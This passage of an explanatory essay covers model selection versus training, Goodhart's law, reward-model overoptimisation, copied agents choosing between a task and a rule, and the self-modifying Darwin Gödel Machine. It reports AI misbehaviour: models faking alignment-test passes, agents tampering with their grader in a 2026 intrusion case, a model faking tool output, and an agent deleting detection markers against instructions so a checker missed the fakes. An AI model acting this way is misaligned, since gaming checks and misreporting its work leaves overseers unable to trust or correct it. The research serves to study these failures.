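| In training, base rate raised | 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% | 1.3 |

In the third row, training has cut the fraction from 9 to 2 but raised the base odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. Training that made the test completely useless would have to raise the base rate above 50% to beat discarding.

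According to the reply, the base rate could rise because a model's aims may settle early. A weak model early in training might be unable to fake a pass, so pressure to pass could give it better aims, which might persist as it became more capable. The same pressure late in training might only teach it to cheat. This is speculation about how aims form, and the reply also describes how training on the test could lower the base rate. If the test rewards a model for confessing to few mistakes, a mostly aligned model that admits its mistakes would score worse than a misaligned model that never admits any.

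The reply also questions whether closeness in the weights settles the matter, since the effect of training also depends on the rest of the cost function. Suppose misaligned models that fail the test already do ten units better on the original cost function than misaligned models that pass. Adding a one-unit penalty for failing may then change very little.

The evidence is mixed on what happens when developers train models against detectors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that this kind of training can fail when the training data differ from the data used to build the detector.

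Discarding models is also expensive. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so developers need an average of 5.6 runs to get one that does. At the reply's hypothetical price of $10 billion per run, the average total would be about $56 billion. A company that could afford only three runs would have a 55% chance of getting no passing model, and it might be tempted to release one that had failed.

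A further objection is that the attempts are not independent. The same community produces the ideas, the models learn from much the same data, and alignment may be easy or hard in general. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and half of the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. A random idea still has a 10% chance of working, and if the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But developers who keep going until a model passes will get a passing model even if alignment is hard. In the easy case 90% of passing models are aligned and in the hard case none are, so the developers' overall chance of ending up with an aligned model is 18%. If four models fail before the fifth passes, the chance that the fifth is aligned is only about 10%, because the failures are evidence that alignment is hard.

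So the 50% holds for repeated draws only if developers know the base rate and the draws are independent. Readers of MacDermott's post raised a similar point, and the discussion settled on the narrower claim that discarding models helps when some training ideas work and others don't. The reply suggests that a good test and a budget for spare runs are better used to find out which training ideas tend to fail and drop them.

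### Choosing by the same test again and again

When developers drop bad ideas, they are using the test to decide what to try next. MacDermott notes that this is how developers normally use a validation score, which is a score on data kept out of training. They also usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. Either habit means they are no longer drawing models at random, and they can end up with models that suit the test better than its purpose, which statisticians call overfitting.

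Choosing the highest score overfits because every score is partly luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies it criticised. They found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and they counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. If ŝₖ is the measured score of version k, and the versions are equally good on average, then

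average of max(ŝ₁, …, ŝₙ) > average of ŝₖ

whenever there are at least two versions and the scores vary at all. The team also submitted two identical copies of one of its own models. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is well within chance, but a company could have published the 1069 and kept quiet about the 1052. If luck moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average.

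A new set of votes would remove this kind of inflation, because the winner's luck would not carry over, but any consistent flaw in the test would remain. Suppose MacDermott's developers take a model that passed, make small changes to it and test the new versions. If the original was misaligned, the new versions will probably inherit whatever let it pass, so they will pass too. A second pass therefore leaves the chance of alignment at 50%, whereas a pass on an independent test of the same quality would raise it to 90%.

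If the developers continue to keep every change that raises the score, they are in effect training on the test by hand. The same can happen when an agent rewrites its own code and a faulty evaluator decides which versions to keep. Selection with inheritance can therefore find the near neighbours that MacDermott worried about, but only by chance, whereas a gradient would point to them.

### Goodhart's law

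People often explain such failures by Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the modern wording dates from 1996, and many of the key ideas were already in a 1969 paper by Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind blind variation and selective retention. In MacDermott's probabilistic version, someone who sees that most things with property B also have property A, and then optimises for B, often finds A no more common than its base rate. His example shows that the law need not apply to someone who merely draws again until something with B turns up.

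Gao and colleagues use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant that separates four ways in which a proxy can fail. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both follow bell curves with a mean of zero, the expected quality of something that scores s is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. These scores are double the expected quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

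Extremal Goodhart can make things worse, because a proxy that works on ordinary cases fails on extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond it. Causal Goodhart arises when two things are correlated but one doesn't cause the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the system being measured manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

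Selection is vulnerable to at least the first three of these, because someone who only picks among finished answers can still pick one that is lucky, bloated or padded. MacDermott's developers avoid extremal Goodhart because they stop at the first model that passes instead of looking for the highest score.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same proxy

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when people do look for the highest score, by selection and by learning. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict how much people will like an answer. Checking this proxy for human judgement against people thousands of times would have been too expensive, so the team replaced the people with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and smaller proxy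 models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

The researchers then optimised a language model's outputs for high proxy scores in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning with the proxy's score as the reward. In both cases they scored the results with the gold model.

To put both methods on one scale, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's answers, using the KL divergence from the previous section. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its probability density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among the winners, so

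KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Sampling 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats and sampling 60,000 gives 10, so each further step away from the original model takes many more samples.

With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

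The gold score R is zero for the original model. α describes how fast R rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. Then 16 samples give a gold score of 0.90, the score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 samples, and by 60,000 samples it has fallen to 0.66. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who could see only that score would have no sign that the gold score was falling.

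Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. They say the curve for reinforcement learning probably doesn't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less but over-optimised by about the same amount. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early.

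Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues concluded that divergence is a poor way to compare methods, since a model can drift in ways that affect neither score. Evolution strategies are an extreme example of this drift. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when the team compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, but reached a higher peak on the gold score.

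This counts against reading MacDermott's example as showing that selection is safe and learning is not. Best-of-n involves selection but no learning, and it still over-optimised. The difference is that a larger n raises the standard an answer has to meet, whereas redrawing until an answer passes a fixed test does not. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that gets the highest possible score. Best-of-16 will return a trick answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 will do so 63% of the time. If instead 18% of answers pass a fixed test, including all the trick answers, the first answer to pass will be a trick answer about 0.6% of the time, however many draws it takes.

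Best-of-n still has one advantage of selection. It does not change the model's weights, so a developer who finds that n was too large can lower it the same day.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and a gold model with the same architecture as the proxies, and could not measure any gap between the gold model and what people want. Later work with other models has mostly found the same pattern. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with n from 1 to 405. The standard type gave its chosen answers the highest proxy scores, but those answers got the lowest gold scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n over-optimises at large n if the reward model has a fixed amount of error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*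 (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, which was how the result depends on the number of comparisons M behind the proxy. In their mathematical model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and no method with a divergence of K can gain more than

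σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The K in this limit offers an explanation for the early rise in the gold score, which Gao and colleagues had found to be roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence. With n = 16 the limit is 1.92σ, and choosing the best of 16 with a perfect proxy would gain 1.77σ, so the limit is fairly tight. The M in it means that searching harder stops paying once it has used up what the comparisons can teach. With p at 1% and 300,000 comparisons, that happens at a divergence of 8.7, or about 16,000 samples.

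To test the part about M, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. The peak gold score rose roughly with the square root of log M. But for the smallest proxy, log M alone fitted almost as well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. The results were nearly the same for best-of-n and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning, which gives each sampled answer a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. The researchers did not train a language model on the proxy or use human preferences, so it is still unknown whether the law applies to real training.

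One remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this k times should add βd log k to the final gold score under reinforcement learning, if the constants stay the same each time. The 2026 survey reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller benefits each time. Another remedy is to combine several reward models, which reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). *Whether or Where?* (2026) checks whether a higher rank on the proxy still goes with higher quality among the top candidates, and uses the result to limit how many candidates to sample.

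*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always the best one for selecting answers by best-of-n, but that training with it can be very slow. Suppose one reward model gives two answers 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Best-of-2 picks the same answer with either. But a reinforcement learning update depends on the difference between the rewards, so the update from the second reward model is fifty times smaller. Multiplying the rewards won't always fix this, because a reward model's scores may differ mainly among answers that the language model hardly ever gives.

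In one experiment, training on a reward model that ranked answers perfectly but scored them close together raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. (Another reward model again stood in for the true reward.) During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect proxy even worked better than training on the true reward itself. When training went on for long enough, though, the true reward levelled off sooner with a proxy and sometimes fell. A developer judging a reward model therefore has to consider whether it will be used to choose answers or to train a model, as well as how accurate it is.

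### Training on selected outputs

Developers can also select answers and then train the model on the ones they kept. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) refers to a 2024 method of this kind, best-of-n distillation, which trains a model to directly give the answers that best-of-n would have picked. Like reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, this combines selection among answers with learning in the model, whereas ordinary best-of-n, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), only reranks answers.

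Inheritance makes a large difference here. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a trick that always wins. Best-of-16 then returns a trick answer 15% of the time. If the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly, 15% of its ordinary answers will contain the trick. A second round of best-of-16 raises the share to 92%. Two rounds have the same effect as one round of best-of-256, and four rounds the same as best-of-65,536, which is slightly beyond the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. A developer who never samples more than 16 answers at a time can therefore over-optimise as badly as one who samples tens of thousands.

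A fixed pass mark would not escalate like this. If the model learned to reproduce a random sample of its passing answers, every answer would pass in the next round, and selection would have no further effect. But real training also makes similar answers more likely, including some that nobody has tested, so MacDermott's theorem no longer covers the result.

Developers can also use selected answers to train the reward model, so the proxy's earlier choices can influence what the next proxy learns. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that comparing the best and worst answers from a pool can improve a reward model, but warns that a higher-scoring answer doesn't necessarily make a comparison more informative.

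In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied a hybrid called online direct preference optimisation. The model writes two stories in response to the same prompt, and another language model, the judge, picks one. Training then makes the chosen story more likely relative to the rejected one, and the changed model writes the next pair. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. A larger gold model, trained on Reddit users' votes, rated the results.

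On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with the immediate judges reached higher gold ratings. With one reasoning judge, the trained model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained version of that judge was far less accurate on the fixed set, but the model trained with it was rated 542 after the same number of steps. During training, each judge compared stories from a model that was changing in response to its verdicts, rather than a fixed set.

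It is less clear that reasoning itself was the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The gold model is also a proxy, and it matched the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs it had not trained on. Raychev and colleagues repeated a small part of the comparison with a different reference model, and the result was inconclusive.

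## Copied agents that must choose between a task and a rule

The developers' test in the previous section always rewarded the same thing, but real evaluators are less consistent. A company may keep an assistant because it sent a document promptly, and later withdraw a similar one because it sent a document it should have withheld. In *Alignment by Socialization*, a preprint from November 2026, Brennan, Lo and Zhao model what happens to copied agents when the rewarded behaviour changes between rounds. In their model, selection and learning can produce exactly the same average behaviour.

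### Why an 80/20 division grows fastest

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a confidential document. The assistant can complete the task by sending it or follow a rule by withholding it. A lineage contains a very large number of copies of this assistant, and all face this choice in each generation. Every copy inherits the same probability f of choosing the task, but each makes its own choice. Evaluators then reward either the task or the rule, the same one for every copy. A copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

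Each copy inherits the probability f and makes its own choice. When selection rewards the task in one generation, only copies that chose the task survive, but their successors choose again with the same f. Selection therefore acts only between lineages with different values of f.

Suppose that in each generation, evaluators reward the task with 80% probability and the rule otherwise. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, and no other policy succeeds more often. But if every copy in a lineage does this, the lineage dies out the first time evaluators reward the rule. Such a lineage lasts five generations on average, and about 11% survive ten.

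If 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% the rule, some will survive whichever action the evaluators reward. Each copy now succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the lineage grows faster in the long run than with any other division. A generation that rewards the task multiplies its size by mf, and one that rewards the rule multiplies it by m(1 − f). After 80 generations of the first kind and 20 of the second, the lineage has grown by a factor of m¹⁰⁰ f⁸⁰ (1 − f)²⁰. Taking the logarithm and dividing by 100 gives the growth rate per generation:

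log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

Its slope, 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), is zero only at f = 0.8. With m = 2, a lineage with f = 0.8 grows by about 21% per generation in the long run. A lineage that divides its copies equally doesn't grow, because half of them leave two copies each and the rest leave none.

The lineage that always chooses the task has a higher average size than one with the 80/20 division. With m = 2, its expected size grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation, compared with 1.36 for the 80/20 division. But after 100 generations only about one in five billion of the lineages that always choose the task would still exist, and that one would be large enough to account for the whole average.

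The model comes from *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011), which used it to explain a habit called probability matching. People guessing the tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time tend to guess heads about 60% of the time, although always guessing heads would be right more often. Brennan and Lo showed that natural selection could favour this habit when good and bad conditions affect a whole population together. Their explanation doesn't require individuals to learn, or even to have nervous systems.

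### Growth regret

Growth regret is the growth rate a lineage loses by not using the best division. If evaluators reward the task with probability p, it is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is a KL divergence, the measure used earlier for how far a trained model has drifted from the original. Here it compares how often evaluators reward each action with how often the copies choose it. For a 90/10 division in the example, it is 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044 per generation. After 100 generations, a lineage with this division would typically be about 1% as large as one with the 80/20 division.

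A 70/30 division, which is equally far from 80/20, has a regret of only 0.026. Regret is higher when too few copies take the less common action than when too many do, and it is infinite when none do. If evaluators never reward the task in some situation, however, the best f there is exactly 0. The formula therefore covers both strict rules and trade-offs. Lo and Zhao (2026) use the same measure in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* to compare how quickly lineages recover after their environment changes.

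### Three policies

Developers rarely know in advance how often evaluators will reward each action. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies in a simulated environment with 144 equally likely situations, which differ in how valuable the task is (u) and how much is at stake in the rule (v). Both u and v range from 0.25 to 3. In the 60 situations where v is at least 2, evaluators never reward doing the task. In the other 84, they sometimes reward doing the task and sometimes reward following the rule, and they favour the task more as u rises relative to v.

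The first policy always chooses the task. Evaluators reward the rule in 61% of generations here, so the policy's lineage lasts about 1.6 generations on average. Yet it is the fastest-growing policy in the model's sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. A company that copies the agents that score best in the sandbox will therefore favour a policy that fails as soon as anyone enforces the rule.

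A second policy gives the task and the rule fixed weights, a and b, and chooses the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(au − bv))

The weights with the lowest growth regret are a = 2.18 and b = 2.98. With these weights, the assistant sends a document that evaluators never want it to send (v = 2.5) about 0.5% of the time if u is 1, 29% if u is 3, and 99.6% if u is 6, which represents a request far more urgent than any in the simulation. The penalty for breaking the rule stays at 2.98 × 2.5 = 7.45, while the weighted value of the task, 2.18u, can rise without limit and exceeds the penalty once u passes 3.4. Doubling b would only raise that threshold to 6.8. Setting a to zero would make the assistant ignore the value of the task, but then it could never choose the task more than half the time, even where evaluators almost always reward it.

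The third policy learns from experience. For each situation, the lineage counts how many times it has met the situation (n) and how many of those times evaluators rewarded the task (k). It then chooses the task with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β describe its starting disposition. If both are 1, it starts at 50%, and after eight task rewards in ten encounters it reaches 9/12, or 75%. The value of the task isn't in the formula, so an urgent request can't buy a violation in a situation the lineage already knows.

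After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, the learned policy had a growth regret of 0.005, compared with 0.074 for the best fixed weights. But it took about 1,260 generations to overtake them. It also still broke the strict rules about 0.7% of the time, and in 20 of the 60 situations with such rules, it broke them more often than the fixed weights did.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the learned policy has a separate record for each of 144 situations and the fixed policy has two numbers for all of them. Brennan and colleagues show that an agent with a single score for each action could reproduce the learned policy exactly. The weakness they identify is therefore in fixed linear weights, and a more flexible scoring rule would not necessarily have it. A weakness of the counting rule is that it returns to its starting disposition in a new situation, unless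 the designers have it use experience from similar situations.

### The same average from selection alone

A population can follow the counting rule without any learning. Suppose it contains many lineages whose values of f are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and never change. In a generation that rewards the task, a lineage with f = 0.9 grows nine times as much as one with f = 0.1, and the population's average f rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A single lineage that learns by the counting rule would also move from 1/2 to 2/3. Brennan and colleagues prove that the population's average f and the learner's f remain equal after any sequence of rewards. This is another case of the match between Bayes's rule and the replicator equation, here with an action to choose. In the Price equation, the change would be all selection for the population and all transmission for the single lineage.

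After eight task rewards in ten generations, every copy in the learning lineage chooses the task with probability 75%. In the selected population, 75% is only the average across lineages, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Someone who tests one agent from that population could easily pick one that is much more or less likely than average to choose the task. Retesting a saved older copy would also distinguish learning from selection.

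The match depends on which values of f the lineages start with, because selection can't create new ones. It also fails if copies that took the unrewarded action leave successors.

### Socialization and how it reverses

When human judgements supply the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call the learning process socialization. It can be undone. Suppose a lineage has met a situation many times and people have always rewarded the rule. Its developers then train it further in a sandbox that always rewards the task. Starting from α = β = 1, after h encounters with people and n in the sandbox, the lineage chooses the task with probability

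(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

This reaches one half when n equals h, so undoing 1,000 encounters takes another 1,000, but violations begin much earlier. The table's last column assumes that an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter. The learner with the shorter memory moves its probability 10% of the way towards the latest rewarded action each time, so the effect of old experience fades.

| Memory | Encounters that rewarded the rule | Sandbox encounters until half the copies choose the task | Sandbox encounters until a violation is more likely than not |
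|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Moves 10% each time | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Moves 10% each time | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

With full memory, the probability of a violation rises by about 1/h with each sandbox encounter, so the accumulated risk grows with the square of n. The last column therefore grows roughly as √(2h log 2), and a hundred times as much experience delays the first violation only about tenfold. At 1,000 earlier encounters, a violation is more likely than not by the 37th sandbox encounter, when fewer than 4% of the copies choose the task. If the evaluator checks 100 copies each time, a violation is more likely than not by the 4th. A large deployment will therefore show violations long before its average behaviour changes noticeably.

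Extra experience soon stops helping the learner with the shorter memory. Seven sandbox encounters are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long people have rewarded following the rule. A short memory is still an advantage when human judgements change, because the learner can adapt without first outweighing years of old observations. Full memory also preserves bad lessons. If the sandbox comes first and lasts 100 encounters, the lineage starts out breaking the rule 99% of the time, and it takes about 100 encounters with people to bring this down to half.

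### Learned restraint or a ban

A developer could instead remove the task action in certain situations. Sandbox training can't weaken such a ban, but neither can evidence that the ban was a mistake. A less rigid option is to give the agent strong starting beliefs. Setting β to 10,000, for instance, makes the agent begin as if it had already seen evaluators reward the rule about 10,000 times. A developer could also build in a 99.9% belief that evaluators never reward the task, though a single task reward would remove that belief.

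Brennan and colleagues calculated the loss from each choice over 139 encounters with one situation. The developer believes that evaluators never reward the task. This is true in the two middle columns, but in the last column evaluators reward it 5% of the time.

| Starting belief | Expected violations by one copy, if right | Chance that 100 copies never break the rule, if right | Chance that a deployment of 100 copies survives, if wrong |
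|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = β = 1) | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% sure | 0.001 | 91% | 0.5% |
| Ban | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The third column matters when a single violation can end the whole deployment, for example because a regulator stops it. In that case, only the ban is completely safe. If a violation removes only the copy that committed it, a strong starting belief does almost as well as a ban when the developer is right.

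The last column shows the effect of the opposite mistake. If all 100 copies refuse the task when evaluators reward it, none is left to copy and the lineage ends. A lineage under the ban lasts 20 encounters on average. The agent that is 99.9% sure would correct itself after one reward for the task, but its lineage usually doesn't survive the first encounter in which evaluators reward the task. In the theoretical lineage with unlimited copies, it always survives because a tiny fraction will have chosen the task. Real deployments have limited numbers of copies, so the 0.5% figure is more realistic.

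These results support using bans when developers are confident about the rule and learning when they aren't. But the low survival figures probably exaggerate the harm of a mistaken ban. An assistant that wrongly refuses one request in twenty will annoy its users, but the company is unlikely to withdraw every copy after the first wrong refusal.

### Experiments with small networks

Neural networks don't keep counts, so Brennan and colleagues tested whether small ones would behave like the counting rule. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units, took u and v as inputs, and produced a probability of choosing the task. Some networks learned to predict which action evaluators would reward. Others learned from the rewards for their own actions through REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. The team trained one network of each kind only on the newest observation and another with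 replay, which uses random samples from the network's whole history. All took four gradient steps per generation, on 64 samples each.

The networks went through 20,000 generations with simulated human rewards and then 3,000 in a sandbox, which gave about 21 sandbox encounters per situation. The results are averages over five runs. The middle column covers the 60 situations in which people never reward the task. The last column gives results for a request with u = 6 and v = 2.5, tested before the sandbox phase. The request's task value is twice the highest in training.

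| Learner | Growth regret before the sandbox | Violations after the sandbox | Violations at u = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 0.005 | 13% | 50% |
| Prediction, with replay | 0.001 | 12% | 9% |
| Prediction, newest only | 0.13 | Over 99% | 8% |
| REINFORCE, with replay | 1.1 | At most 0.01% | 69% |
| REINFORCE, newest only | 1.3 | 100% | 83% |

The prediction network needed replay to keep the rule. In a further test, the team gave it 14, 139 or 1,389 encounters per situation before the sandbox. With replay, it reversed its behaviour after 15, 129 and 1,197 sandbox encounters respectively, close to what the counting rule predicts. Without replay, it reversed after one encounter, regardless of its earlier experience. This agrees with Erden and Faltings's point about mixing old examples with new ones to prevent forgetting.

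The REINFORCE network with replay obeyed the strict rules best in familiar situations, despite its high growth regret. This is probably because about 139 of the 160 encounters it remembered for each of these situations still rewarded following the rule, so refusing still had the higher expected reward. Its regret is high because it also makes the same choice nearly every time in situations where evaluators sometimes reward each action, which is sensible for one agent but dangerous for a lineage. Low growth regret and obedience to strict rules are therefore separate achievements. A developer who cares mainly about the rules might prefer this network, at least until it receives a request more valuable than any in its training.

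Another prediction network trained only on the newest observation had an extra input marking the situations with strict rules. The extra input made it less reliable on the unfamiliar request, raising violations from 8% to 43%. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because the violation rate with the extra input ranged from 13% to 96% across the five runs.

### How much depends on the assumptions

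The 80/20 result holds only if all copies face the same outcome in each generation. If each copy had its own evaluator, with the same 80% chance of rewarding the task, a large lineage that always chose the task would lose about a fifth of its copies in each generation and never die out. Always choosing the task would then be best for the lineage as well as for each copy. If the copies share an outcome in half of the generations and have separate outcomes in the rest, the lineage does best by choosing the task 88% of the time. If they share an outcome in only a tenth of generations, the best share is 97%. Most real deployments presumably combine shared outcomes, such as those set by a platform-wide policy, with mostly separate ones, such as customers' judgments of their own assistants.

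The assumption that copying is all-or-nothing matters as much. Suppose a copy that breaks the rule when evaluators reward following it keeps 10% of the successors it would otherwise have had. The best share of task choices then rises from 80% to 89%. If the copy keeps 20% or more, always choosing the task is best, even though evaluators still reward following the rule in a fifth of generations. A company could therefore cut the use of rule-breaking versions by 80% every time evaluators reward following the rule and still be selecting for agents that always break it.

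Leniency towards refusals has the opposite effect. If a copy that refuses a rewarded task keeps half of its successors, and one that breaks the rule keeps none, always following the rule is best as long as evaluators reward the task in no more than half of generations. An agent that estimated how often the task is rewarded could then follow the rule without exception and still change its behaviour if the evidence changed.

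The model also takes the rewards as given. It includes how often evaluators reward each action, but not who the evaluators are or whether they are right, so an agent can learn bad judgements as thoroughly as good ones. It also assumes that agents can't influence their own evaluation. Brennan and colleagues begin their paper with a case where agents tried to. In the summer of 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the case doesn't establish how the agents acquired this behaviour.

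Brennan and colleagues tested small networks, not a language model. They say it remains open whether language models match probabilities, keep what they learned from people through later training, or break rules more often as tasks become more valuable. Their agents had only two choices, whereas a deployed assistant can also ask for clarification or leave the decision to a person. Training a language model on human feedback can produce much more flexible trade-offs than two fixed weights, and the model won't necessarily match how often people reward each action.

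A proposed experiment would use an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download. Researchers would give the model tasks that conflict with a rule. They would train it on human judgements and then in a sandbox, or in the reverse order, and compare training with and without replay. They would also raise the value of the task while keeping the rule the same. If the model breaks the rule more often as the task's value rises, it is behaving as though a fixed penalty restrained it, and a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh the rule.

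## Agents that rewrite their own code, and how fast each mechanism adapts

In the previous section, evaluators decided which agents were copied, and no agent changed the design of its successors. Since 2025, researchers have also built agents that write modified versions of themselves. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

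### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them entirely. It was the first entry in an archive from which all later agents descend.

Each cycle starts by randomly picking a parent agent from the archive. Agents with higher test scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working children are less likely, but every agent has some chance. A language model then reads the parent's code and the records of its test results, and suggests one new feature. The parent receives this suggestion as an ordinary programming task and adds the feature to a copy of its own code.

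The modified copy then attempts 10 programming tasks, mainly as a check that it still works. About half the copies fail at this point, and the system discards them. The others attempt 50 more tasks, and the best few attempt another 140. Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Changes in the most successful lineages included a tool that replaced a single passage instead of a whole file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

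### What the archive and the self-modification contributed

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real Python software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. These scores are out of date because they came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that much stronger ones have replaced, and Zhang and colleagues note that newer models can do well on such tests with simpler programs around them. But the comparisons between versions of the system are still informative. The table gives the best agent's score in per cent. Polyglot is a set of tasks in several programming languages, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

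| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Removing the archive hurt performance more than removing the self-modification. Without an archive, every later agent had to build on the latest change, even a bad one. The archive also helped by letting the system return to agents that were not the best at the time. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had each scored lower than their parents.

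The third row suggests that the agents also became better at modifying agents. When the first agent wrote every change, 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

The Polyglot scores in the table come from the same 50 tasks that the system used to choose among agents. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% instead of 38.0%, while the first agent's score barely changed. With 50 tasks, chance typically moves a score by six or seven points. The highest of several dozen scores is therefore likely to be inflated by luck, as with the private model versions on Chatbot Arena.

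The improvements also carried over unevenly to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the first agent's program and 59.5% with the best one. On Polyglot, the best program from the run on that benchmark raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a fake record of a program passing tests that the model had never run. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a fix. The agents' code logged a special marker whenever the model really used a tool, and a checker searched the model's own text for copies of the markers, which would mean the model had faked a tool's output. Agents could score up to 2 points.

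In a run of 150 cycles, one agent scored 1.67 through genuine measures, such as deleting tool output that no tool had produced. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. The second change removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker no longer detected the fake output that the model was still producing.

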